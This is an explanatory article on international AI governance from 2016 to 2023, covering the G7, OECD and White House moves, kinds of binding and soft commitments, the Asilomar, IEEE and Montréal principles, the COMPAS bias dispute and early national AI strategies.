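# International AI governance from ethics principles to frontier risk, 2016–2023

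## AI governance in 2016 and the kinds of international commitment

International AI governance is the set of rules, principles and institutions that states, international organisations and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence across borders. It took shape between 2016, when a few ministries and international bodies first put AI on their agendas, and November 2023, when Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety. During that period, governments, companies and professional associations issued hundreds of documents on how to develop and use AI, almost none of them binding. The exceptions came late and were mostly measures by single governments, such as China's rules for algorithms and the American controls on chip exports.

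In 2016 "AI" mostly meant machine learning. Programmers who use it do not write out the rules for a task. They collect examples, choose a mathematical model with adjustable numbers called parameters, and run a procedure that tunes the parameters until the model fits the examples. Then they test it on cases it has not met. Deep learning, the branch behind most of the recent advances, chains together many simple units, each of which turns several input numbers into one output and passes it on. A White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a measure of the pace: on a well-known image-recognition contest the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's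 best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for that, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), which cited the match among its reasons for taking up AI that year. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries.)

AI systems in 2016 were narrow. AlphaGo could only play Go, and the National Science and Technology Council expected machines with the full range of human abilities to be at least decades away. The Council also argued that fear of superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fear was justified. In either case, it said, the government should address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on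 longer-term issues. That argument holds only if current problems and longer-term risks call for the same policies. By 2023 governments were considering measures, such as reporting requirements for the largest training runs, that are hard to justify by the problems identified in 2016 alone.

### What worried governments

The best-known dispute about bias began in May 2016. Courts in several American states were using COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, to help decide bail and sentences. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold the program, replied that a given score meant roughly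 the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

Both could be right. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of every 1,000 in another. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It will wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend (40%), but only 120 of the 700 in the second (17%). When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot be equal on all these measures at once, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and a commitment to "fairness" in a document leaves that choice open. In July 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges could keep consulting COMPAS scores if the scores came with written warnings and did not decide the sentence.

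Officials had little more than forecasts of how automation would affect jobs. White House economists thought it would hit lower-wage work hardest and might widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. A follow-up report from the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help those who lost out. Privacy concerns had extended beyond data collection to what a system might infer from the data, such as a person's health or intentions. The United States noted that it had built autonomy into some weapons systems for decades, and its agencies were still working on a single government-wide policy. States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014.

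### Three official moves in one year

Japan acted first, when the information and communications ministers of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. It was the first such meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese minister in the chair, distributed a one-page document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed and briefly explained eight principles for developers of networked AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The safety principle involved "giving consideration" so that a system would not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.

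Records of the meeting differ on how much the other ministers agreed to. According to Tsuchiya (2018), a later presentation on the Japanese initiative, they accepted Takaichi's proposal that the G7 lead international discussions on such guidelines as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". Even on this account, Japan's own proposal excluded binding force from the start. The Japan Times (2016) reported only Takaichi's own statement that her call for further discussion was generally supported. The best evidence of what the governments were willing to endorse is the meeting's joint declaration, G7 (2016), which mentions AI in only one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with 5G and robotics, and includes none of the eight principles. The transcript of the closing event, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Joint Press Conference* (2016), shows Takaichi urging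 the G7 to develop AI principles with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke next talked about internet access, data flows and connected devices, and did not mention AI.

The White House report followed on 12 October, after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. Where existing rules already covered a risk, as with cars and aircraft, it advised policymakers to start by asking whether those rules were adequate or needed adapting. If a regulatory response to AI threatened to raise costs or slow useful innovation, they should look for ways to lower the burden without harming safety or fair markets.

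Five weeks later, on 17 November, the OECD's committee on the digital economy held a half-day forum on AI in Paris. Japan's influence was clear. The official who opened the event thanked the Japanese ministry for encouraging the OECD to take up the policy questions, and three of the eleven invited speakers came from Japan. Four others worked for IBM, Facebook, Google or Microsoft. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) records worries about concentrated control of the technology, prejudice in data, and algorithms too complex for people to follow. Some participants thought it might be necessary to prohibit certain uses, including autonomous weapons. The Microsoft speaker noticed that Europeans tended to discuss privacy and fundamental rights where others discussed discrimination. Several participants asked the OECD to write general guidelines, and its staff outlined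 a plan for analysis in 2017 and, if the members agreed, possibly a draft recommendation in 2018.

### The forms a commitment can take

In international governance, "recommendation" is a technical term for one of several forms of commitment that international bodies and states can choose. The form they choose largely determines what happens when someone ignores the text.

| Form | Who can issue it | What follows from a breach |
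|---|---|---|
| Principles document | Anyone: a company, an association, a state, an international body | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| Recommendation | An international organisation, through its governing body | Political pressure, sometimes through reports or peer review |
| Political declaration | States that choose to endorse it | Diplomatic protest and other political responses |
| Treaty | States, and some organisations such as the EU | Legal responsibility: reparation, proportionate countermeasures, and a tribunal where the parties have accepted one |
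| Regulation or statute | A legislature or authority with power over those it addresses | Typically fines, court orders or private claims |

The OECD and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, address their recommendations to governments. Any state, OECD member or not, that formally accepts an OECD recommendation becomes an "adherent" and makes a political commitment to do its best to follow it. UNESCO asks its members for periodic reports. Neither body can penalise a state that does nothing.

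A treaty creates legal duties, but states normally have to ratify it as well as sign it before those duties take effect. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). Treaties also bind states first, and usually affect companies only through national law. The same paper explains that an EU regulation, by contrast, applies in every member state without further legislation and binds private companies directly, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts.

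Lawyers use the term soft law for norms that are meant to guide conduct but create no legal duty. Its boundaries are disputed. Thuerer (2009), in *Soft Law*, describes commitments that are more than policy statements but less than law in the strict sense, including resolutions, codes of conduct and recommendations. It is less clear whether a company's list of AI values also counts. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, coded 41 AI guidelines by issuer and possible legal effect, and concluded that the answer depends on one's theory of international law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, identifies a practical weakness: compliance with soft law rests on reputation, public scrutiny and a firm's internal controls, all of which commercial or political pressure can outweigh.

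Soft norms can become law without a treaty. Burri (2022) argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that vague ethical norms on AI spread directly into domestic law, bypassing international law.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The division into hard and soft is crude, since some treaties require almost nothing and some non-binding texts are very precise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000), a political science paper, offers a finer measure with three separate scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.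 The scales don't measure a rule's results, and a commitment can score high on all three yet be widely ignored or require very little.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, scores high on all three. It binds every member of the organisation. Its rules are exact, requiring, for example, that patents last at least twenty years from the filing date. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can take the case to a panel, whose ruling can be appealed to a standing tribunal, and can eventually win permission to withdraw trade concessions. Such scores can change, as they did in December 2019, when the appeals tribunal lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

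The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is soft law. In it, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War set out shared principles on security and human rights. The signatories deliberately kept legal obligation low by specifying that the act could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, and they delegated almost no authority. Yet parts of it were precise, including a promise to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A state facing a breach could complain and apply political pressure, but it had no legal claim. The act still mattered because dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted its human-rights passages against their own governments for years.

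Precision matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law. A domestic statute can forbid "restraint of trade" and leave the courts to work out what that means. When no court can interpret a vague norm, Abbott and colleagues observe, those it is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Japan's eight principles would have worked this way, since they bound nobody, asked developers to give "consideration" to safety, and named no one to judge whether they had. The forum, the G7, was soft as well. In the same article's table of examples, it is in the bottom row, low on every scale, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power.

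International commitments that start out weak can be strengthened later. In 1985, states agreed a binding but mostly general treaty on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed, binding rules.

### Timeline, 2016 to November 2023

| Date | Instrument or event |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | G7 ministers discuss Japan's eight AI principles |
| October 2016 | White House report on the future of AI |
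| November 2016 | OECD forum on AI |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles |
| March 2017 | Canada's national AI strategy |
| July 2017 | China's New Generation AI Development Plan |
| November 2017 | First meeting of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons |
| December 2018 | Montreal Declaration |
| March 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition, from the engineers' association IEEE |
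| April 2019 | EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles; China's governance principles for AI |
| November 2019 | Eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons |
| February 2020 | European Commission White Paper on AI |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI; Digital Economy Partnership Agreement |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposal for the AI Act |
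| September 2021 | First meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| March 2022 | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| October 2022 | US export controls on advanced chips |
| January 2023 | China's rules on synthetic media take effect |
| February 2023 | US political declaration on military AI |
| May 2023 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process |
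| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments by AI companies |
| August 2023 | China's interim measures on generative AI take effect |
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI; G7 code of conduct for AI developers |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park; Bletchley Declaration |

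## The Asilomar, IEEE and Montreal principles and their influence on states

While governments were still holding workshops on AI, private groups had begun to write principles for it. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The engineers' association IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* in successive versions between 2016 and 2019, and a Canadian university led the work on the Montréal Declaration of 2018. The drafters had no power to bind anyone, so to influence states they had to persuade officials or work with them on official texts.

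### How the drafters worked

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, ran the Asilomar conference by invitation. Before the meeting, its staff condensed the views in existing reports on how to manage AI into a draft list of principles, which they revised after surveying the guests. At the conference, small groups reworked the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and the staff then polled all participants on every version. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone in the room would reject. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term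 issues.

IEEE worked on a larger scale. It has more than 420,000 members, and its standards association, which produced the Wi-Fi standard, started an ethics initiative in 2015. Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the committee on general principles, recalled phone meetings on "a very demanding timetable" and one gathering in The Hague. In December 2016, committees with more than 100 experts released the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* for comment. They received over 200 pages of comments, and over 300 more pages on a second version a year later. By IEEE's count, more than a thousand experts had taken part by 2019, when the first full edition came out. It is almost 300 pages long and has eight general principles, including human rights, transparency and accountability.

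The same committees inspired a series of technical standards, which lay out steps that an outsider can check rather than only naming values. Neither Asilomar nor Montreal produced any. By 2019 IEEE had fourteen projects under way, numbered P7000 to P7013, on subjects such as algorithmic bias, data privacy and fail-safe design. An organisation that follows the lead standard, IEEE 7000, works out which ethical values a planned product affects, turns them into requirements, and keeps records that let a reviewer trace each value through to the design. IEEE approved the project to write it in June 2016 and published it in September 2021 (IEEE, 2021). The standard sets a procedure but no minimum result, so two banks could follow it and still build systems that treat the same loan applicant differently.

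The Montreal drafters consulted the public. The Université de Montréal presented a first draft at a forum on 2 November 2017, as Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration* recounts. More than 500 citizens, experts and other interested parties then took part in 15 deliberation workshops over three months, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. A team of academics from several universities wrote the text, drawing on the consultation, and the declaration was signed on 4 December 2018. The first draft had seven values, and the final version has ten principles. The final version adds separate headings for solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability, and drops the heading for knowledge.

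### Who is responsible when a system does harm

The ten principles of the Montréal Declaration (2018) contain 62 specific provisions, making it much more exact than the Asilomar list. On responsibility, for example, Asilomar's ninth principle describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with a responsibility to shape those implications, but does not specify what they owe to anyone who gets hurt. Under IEEE's principle of accountability, people should create and operate systems so as to provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". IEEE also asks governments and industry to adopt rules on liability.

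The Montréal Declaration assigns responsibility more directly. Under it, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. If a decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, a person must make the final choice when time and circumstances permit, and "the decision to kill must always be made by human beings". But the declaration calls it unreasonable to blame a system's developers or users for harm it causes if the system is proven reliable and was used as intended.

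The three documents apply differently when COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program, wrongly rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. The Asilomar principles give its programmers a moral stake in the error and, because the score is used in court, call for an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The IEEE principles require that somebody be able to give the reasons for the score. The Montréal principles require that the judge make the decision and that the program's code be open to everyone, since a public authority uses it. However, Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, could have invoked the exception for reliable tools, because a tool can be reliable in the sense Northpointe claimed and still misjudge many individuals. Montréal's principles are the most precise of the three, but none of the documents creates a legal obligation or delegates such disputes to a third party.

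### Asilomar's principles on races and advanced AI

Several Asilomar principles went beyond anything in the official documents of 2016. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, and another is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The "capability caution" principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts have no consensus on them. Catastrophic and existential risks should be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Taken literally, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people would deserve as much effort as the certain loss of a million. Another principle covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved version does the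 same again. Systems designed to do this in ways that could lead to rapid gains would need "strict safety and control measures".

Some signatories had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with capability caution as scientific method but thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists with AI tools. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, in effect, with a comparison to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that if AI proves less capable than feared, people will still be in good shape. That argument works only if preparation takes little away from other problems, and Weld's complaint was that it takes away attention. The White House report on AI, published three months before the conference, had taken a view closer to Weld's.

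The two other private documents covered these subjects less. IEEE had committees on the safety of artificial general intelligence and on autonomous weapons, but its 2019 edition, published just before that spring's EU and OECD texts, left out their chapters "for timing reasons". The Montréal Declaration has no provision on superintelligence or self-improving systems. It comes closest when it advises restricting public access to an algorithm whose misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Most state documents before 2023 also left out catastrophic risk and self-improvement. Autonomous weapons already had their own forum at the UN.

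### From private principles to state texts

Similar wording is poor evidence that the Asilomar, IEEE and Montreal principles influenced states. Many later state texts also call for transparency, safety, privacy and accountability, but all four were already on the list that Japan brought to the G7 in April 2016, before any of the three private documents existed. An official text that names one of the three as a source is better evidence, as is proof that the same people worked on both texts.

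Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution in April 2018 to back the Asilomar principles. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) endorsed them as "guiding values" for both building AI and making policy on it. Kiley based his case partly on who had signed the principles, telling Techwire that the signatories included the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed the list. The senate gave final approval on 30 August, and neither house recorded a vote against the resolution.

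The resolution had no legal effect, because such resolutions only express the legislature's opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called it "historic" but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Five years later, another member proposed a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis prepared for the vote on it, recommended the principles as a guide for future policy but named no law that had followed from the first endorsement. The assembly passed the new resolution 74 to 0, but it died in the senate, according to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023).

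The evidence of influence at the OECD comes from the membership of the expert group that helped prepare its 2019 recommendation. The OECD lists more than 50 members, including Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of IEEE's standards association. Ali Hessami, who chaired the work on the IEEE 7000 standard, contributed to a subgroup. Nobody on the list represented the Future of Life Institute or the Université de Montréal. IEEE clearly had access, but so did dozens of government delegates, Microsoft, IBM, trade unions and privacy campaigners, and membership alone can't show whose ideas prevailed. In 2019 IEEE claimed that *Ethically Aligned Design* had been guiding policy at the UN and the OECD, but gave no example. Its claim about the EU is better supported, because the draft guidelines of the EU's expert group named the IEEE document as a major source of inspiration.

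The Montreal team had a formal role in UNESCO's consultation on AI ethics. In 2020, UNESCO chose the AI institute Mila and Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal, to run public deliberations on a draft recommendation by 24 experts. The Quebec government helped pay for them, according to Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics*. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team trained local facilitators, who brought together groups of eight to ten people for nearly three hours. Each group discussed an imagined use of AI and judged whether the parts of the draft that applied to it were sufficient, relevant and workable. These 37 workshops involved 287 people. Another 324 attended 11 shorter online sessions, which the team admits left less room for argument. In all, 611 people from 54 countries took part.

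It is less certain how much this changed the Recommendation. The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* presents the final text as the result of the participants' report and the experts' work. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), a UNESCO speaker gave the workshops a smaller role, mentioning "some inputs" from them alongside more than 50,000 online comments and a round of regional consultations. Neither account identifies a Montréal principle that entered the Recommendation. UNESCO demonstrably took a method from Montreal, along with the people to run it. Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, said in *Principles and recommendations for ethical development of AI* (2018) that a new observatory on the effects of AI would "most certainly be based on the principles". The declaration still has no legal force in 2026.

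IEEE's standards spread more slowly. In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 under a fast-track procedure (ISO, 2022), but they are not governments and their standards are voluntary. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7000 Model Process Addressing Ethical Concerns During System Design* lists the IEEE 7000 series under AI in a European repository, and the British AI Standards Hub includes the series' standard on data privacy. These entries help officials find the standards but do not oblige anyone to use them. In 2025 an IEEE newsletter used a hypothetical example, not an actual case, to explain how a regulator might rely on the standards. UNESCO's ethics framework has also influenced IEEE, which in December 2025 approved a project on AI and climate that it aligned with the framework.

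### The charge that a small group set the agenda

Critics see the Asilomar process as self-regulation by people with money at stake. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares it with a 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safeguards for recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genetic material from different organisms. The researchers who led that meeting worked with public funds on laboratory hazards they understood, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health turned their safeguards into guidelines for the research it funded. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, later warned that it would be too late for this approach once corporate scientists dominated a field. By 2017, companies were already among the leaders in AI, and no agency was ready to turn the 23 principles into requirements.

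Blue and Hogan also object that the public had no say in the agenda and that leading critics of existing AI harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent. The text partly supports their criticism, since none of the 23 principles mentions discrimination or bias, although the dispute over COMPAS had begun only eight months earlier. The group of people involved in these efforts was also small. Francesca Rossi of IBM signed the Asilomar principles and co-chaired an IEEE committee. Yoshua Bengio also signed them, sat on the Montréal Declaration's steering committee, and headed the institute that UNESCO later chose for its consultation.

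The record of governments gives less support to their further claim that Asilomar set the agenda for AI governance, because its most distinctive principles were mostly absent from state documents before 2023. The claim is more plausible for that year, when the Future of Life Institute quoted one of the principles in an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The format is still in use. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar again, and the organisers then adopted a new set of principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets them out.

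IEEE and the Montreal drafters both published drafts and revised them after hearing from outsiders, which is a good answer to the charge of secrecy. IEEE drew contributors from six continents and discussed Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu ethics alongside Aristotle and Kant. The Montreal text has an explicit provision against discrimination. Still, people who comment on hundreds of pages about engineering ethics are mostly professionals, and the Montreal drafters acknowledged that their principles reflected the culture of their own society.

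The UNESCO deliberations reached many more countries, but Noiseau and colleagues report that 73% of participants had a university degree. Indigenous participants from several countries called their inclusion tokenistic and thought the agenda and results had been settled in advance. They were commenting near the end of the consultation on a draft written without them, and they asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples from the start.

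## The first national AI strategies, 2017–2020

Governments had the budgets that the private drafters lacked, and from 2017 they began to publish national AI strategies, which set out what a government wants from AI for the country and how it plans to get it. A typical strategy funds research, trains or recruits specialists, opens public data to developers, supports chosen industries and includes some passages on ethics. Governments commonly invest where they think their country has an advantage, as Civil Service College Singapore's *Strategising AI at the National Level* points out, and some favour particular industries such as logistics, energy or health. Few of these strategies created any law, but they are relevant to international governance because they show what each government wanted before negotiations on common principles began.

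Canada is usually considered the first country to have a national AI strategy, which its government announced in the federal budget of March 2017. The same month, Japan published a three-phase plan to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and transport. China's much more ambitious plan followed in July. In October the United Arab Emirates launched a strategy and appointed what it called the world's first minister for AI, and Finland had a strategy by the end of the year. France followed in March 2018, Britain in April, India in June and Germany in November. In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the first American AI strategy issued by a president. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 95 by the end of 2025. They included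 any document that dealt only with AI and covered a whole country, whatever its title, but excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI.

### Canada, France, India and the United States

Canada was trying to stop a brain drain. In March 2013 Google had bought a year-old start-up belonging to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students. Other American companies then hired away professors and students, and university administrators and business executives lobbied Ottawa for money to keep them, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* The 2017 federal budget gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to fund professorships and graduate training with three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The first of four goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence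 Strategy* was to increase the number of "outstanding artificial intelligence researchers and skilled graduates", and another was to lead international thinking on AI's economic, ethical and legal effects. Department of Finance Canada's announcement, *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), did not mention ethics and promised to make Canada a world-leading destination for companies investing in AI.

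That plan did not commit Canada to any domestic or international rules. Canada turned to international cooperation afterwards, putting AI on the agenda of its 2018 G7 presidency and working with France on an international body of experts. The government also kept adding money at home. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget, mostly for research and for helping businesses adopt AI, with C$8.6 million for work on standards. In June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a successor, "AI for All". It includes more than C$2 billion in spending and focuses on technological sovereignty and public trust, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

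France emphasised sovereignty from the start. The prime minister had asked Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and member of parliament, to propose a strategy. Villani's report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 28 March 2018, and the next day President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, more than fifteen times Canada's first commitment. The report described France and Europe as already "cybercolonies" in many respects, dependent on American and Chinese firms. It proposed that Europe pool its data and build up its own industry, and that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, where the state could steer demand. Villani also wanted to double the starting pay of public researchers, for much the same reason that Canada was funding professorships.

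On ethics, the French report proposed "discrimination impact assessments", modelled on the privacy assessments in EU data protection law. Developers would check before release whether their system might treat some groups worse than others. The report was advice to the government, and Macron's programme adopted its ideas for research institutes and open data but did not make the assessments a legal duty. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes how France in 2026 still has no central authority for AI and spreads the work over existing bodies.

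NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published its AI strategy in June 2018 as a discussion paper titled "#AIforAll". It chose five fields where the market alone might not deliver: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It also proposed that India become an "AI garage" for the developing world, where engineers would build tools for Indian conditions and then export them. For example, a program that checks eye scans for diabetic damage in a rural clinic without a specialist would be as useful in Kenya or Indonesia. Unlike France, India was less concerned about depending on foreign technology than about whether poor countries would get technology that suited them. On ethics, NITI Aayog suggested a council at each new research centre and a data protection law. However, a discussion paper could not commit the ministries, and large-scale funding came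 only in March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with about US$1.25 billion over five years. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 still relied on existing law rather than a new AI statute.

The American order, titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", contained no new money either. It directed agencies that fund research to prioritise AI within their existing budgets. A year later the White House pledged to double non-defence spending on AI research, to nearly $2 billion a year by 2022. The order aimed to reduce barriers to the use of AI, open foreign markets to American firms, and keep critical technology from "strategic competitors" and hostile states. It also called for protecting civil liberties and privacy, largely to secure the public trust needed for wide adoption. This was the most openly competitive of the four strategies,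 and officials soon began to talk of an AI race with China. As a presidential order, it could direct federal agencies, while the Villani report and the NITI Aayog paper could only make recommendations. It set deadlines, including 180 days for the White House budget office to draft guidance on regulating AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again prioritised American leadership and the removal of regulation.

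### National principles and the agencies they bound

Several governments published principles alongside their strategies or soon after. The governments addressed these principles to different people, which largely determined whether any public agency had to act.

| Document | Addressed to | What an agency had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework (January 2019, revised January 2020) | Private organisations | Nothing |
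| Japan, Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (March 2019) | Society as a whole, especially the legislature and ministries | Bear seven principles in mind; no deadline or report |
| Australia, AI Ethics Principles (November 2019) | Anyone who designs or uses AI | Nothing; eight voluntary principles |
| United States, Guidance for Regulation of AI Applications (November 2020) | Federal agencies that regulate | Consider ten principles before regulating; publish a plan by May 2021 |

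Japan's seven principles kept privacy, security, transparency and accountability from the list its minister took to the G7 in 2016, and added education, fair competition and innovation as separate principles. The government expected companies to write their own rules in the same spirit. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes the technology and has no penalties for companies.

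Singapore's framework is the most practical of these documents. Its two guiding principles are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be centred on people. The rest is advice on how to run a company that uses AI. For example, managers decide how closely people should supervise a system by estimating how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. An online shop might let software recommend products without anyone checking each one, since a bad suggestion would do little harm, while a hospital would want a doctor to make the final diagnosis. The framework is far more precise than Japan's text, but companies were not required to follow it. Singapore has since added frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents, and Clingendael finds that the country still strongly emphasises standards and guidelines.

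One of Australia's eight principles, contestability, was unusual at the time. Under it, people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its result. The government left it to developers to provide a way to do this. In 2024 it proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but dropped them as a separate regime in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Dogan Kosterit (2026) traces that reversal in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*.

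Most of the duties in the United States guidance, which covered AI outside the government, restrained regulators. An agency thinking about a new rule had to weigh fairness, transparency and safety, along with costs, flexibility and the effect on innovation, and consider whether existing law or a voluntary standard would be enough. The budget office told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard". The guidance placed no duty on Northpointe, the seller of the COMPAS risk scores. A federal regulator with power over a similar product would have had to consider whether the product discriminated, and then show that the benefits of any new rule justified the costs.

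Compliance with the guidance was poor. In December 2022 researchers at Stanford University could find the required plans for only five of 41 agencies. The guidance scored fairly high on obligation, because agencies answer to the president, but very low on delegation, because no court or independent body could enforce it. The White House did not publicly press agencies for the missing plans.

Canada went further, at least with its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, was not part of the 2017 strategy but was issued by the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal civil service. A department that wants software to make or support a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa, must first complete an impact assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels. The department must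 give an explanation to anyone it refuses at all but the lowest level, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. The directive does not apply to private companies, but it turned several of the values in the principles documents, including transparency, into administrative steps for departments.

### Ethics as a competitive brand

Critics often say that the strategies were about growth and used ethics mainly as a competitive brand. They are right about growth. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 supported national research and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Ethical use appeared as a principle in 68, but human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation or concentrated on legislation. The researchers warn of ethics washing, or ethical language without matching commitments. More than half their sample dates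 from after 2020, so these figures don't describe the first wave alone.

An earlier study, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), examined documents published between January 2016 and July 2019, including 54 from governments and intergovernmental bodies. These public documents gave more weight to economic growth and unemployment than company documents did. Schiff and colleagues concluded that an "economic logic" substantially drove the public sector and that official texts often treated ethics as a side consideration or even an obstacle. Still, more than half of the public documents discussed in some detail how a particular law applied to AI. That detail and the concern about unemployment suggest that governments were not interested only in their image.

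Ethics appears more prominent when measures are counted instead of themes. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, divided the strategies of 22 countries and the EU into 1,829 measures. The largest group, 941, involved money, mostly direct public investment. But 400 measures, about 22%, referred to responsible development. Of these, 311 included a specific action and 89 only flagged an issue for later. The share of measures that referred to responsible development was above 30% in Germany and below average in Japan, and it had little to do with how interventionist a government was. The United States came out closest to a market-oriented state and Germany to one that invests heavily, and many governments planned both to promote AI and to regulate it.

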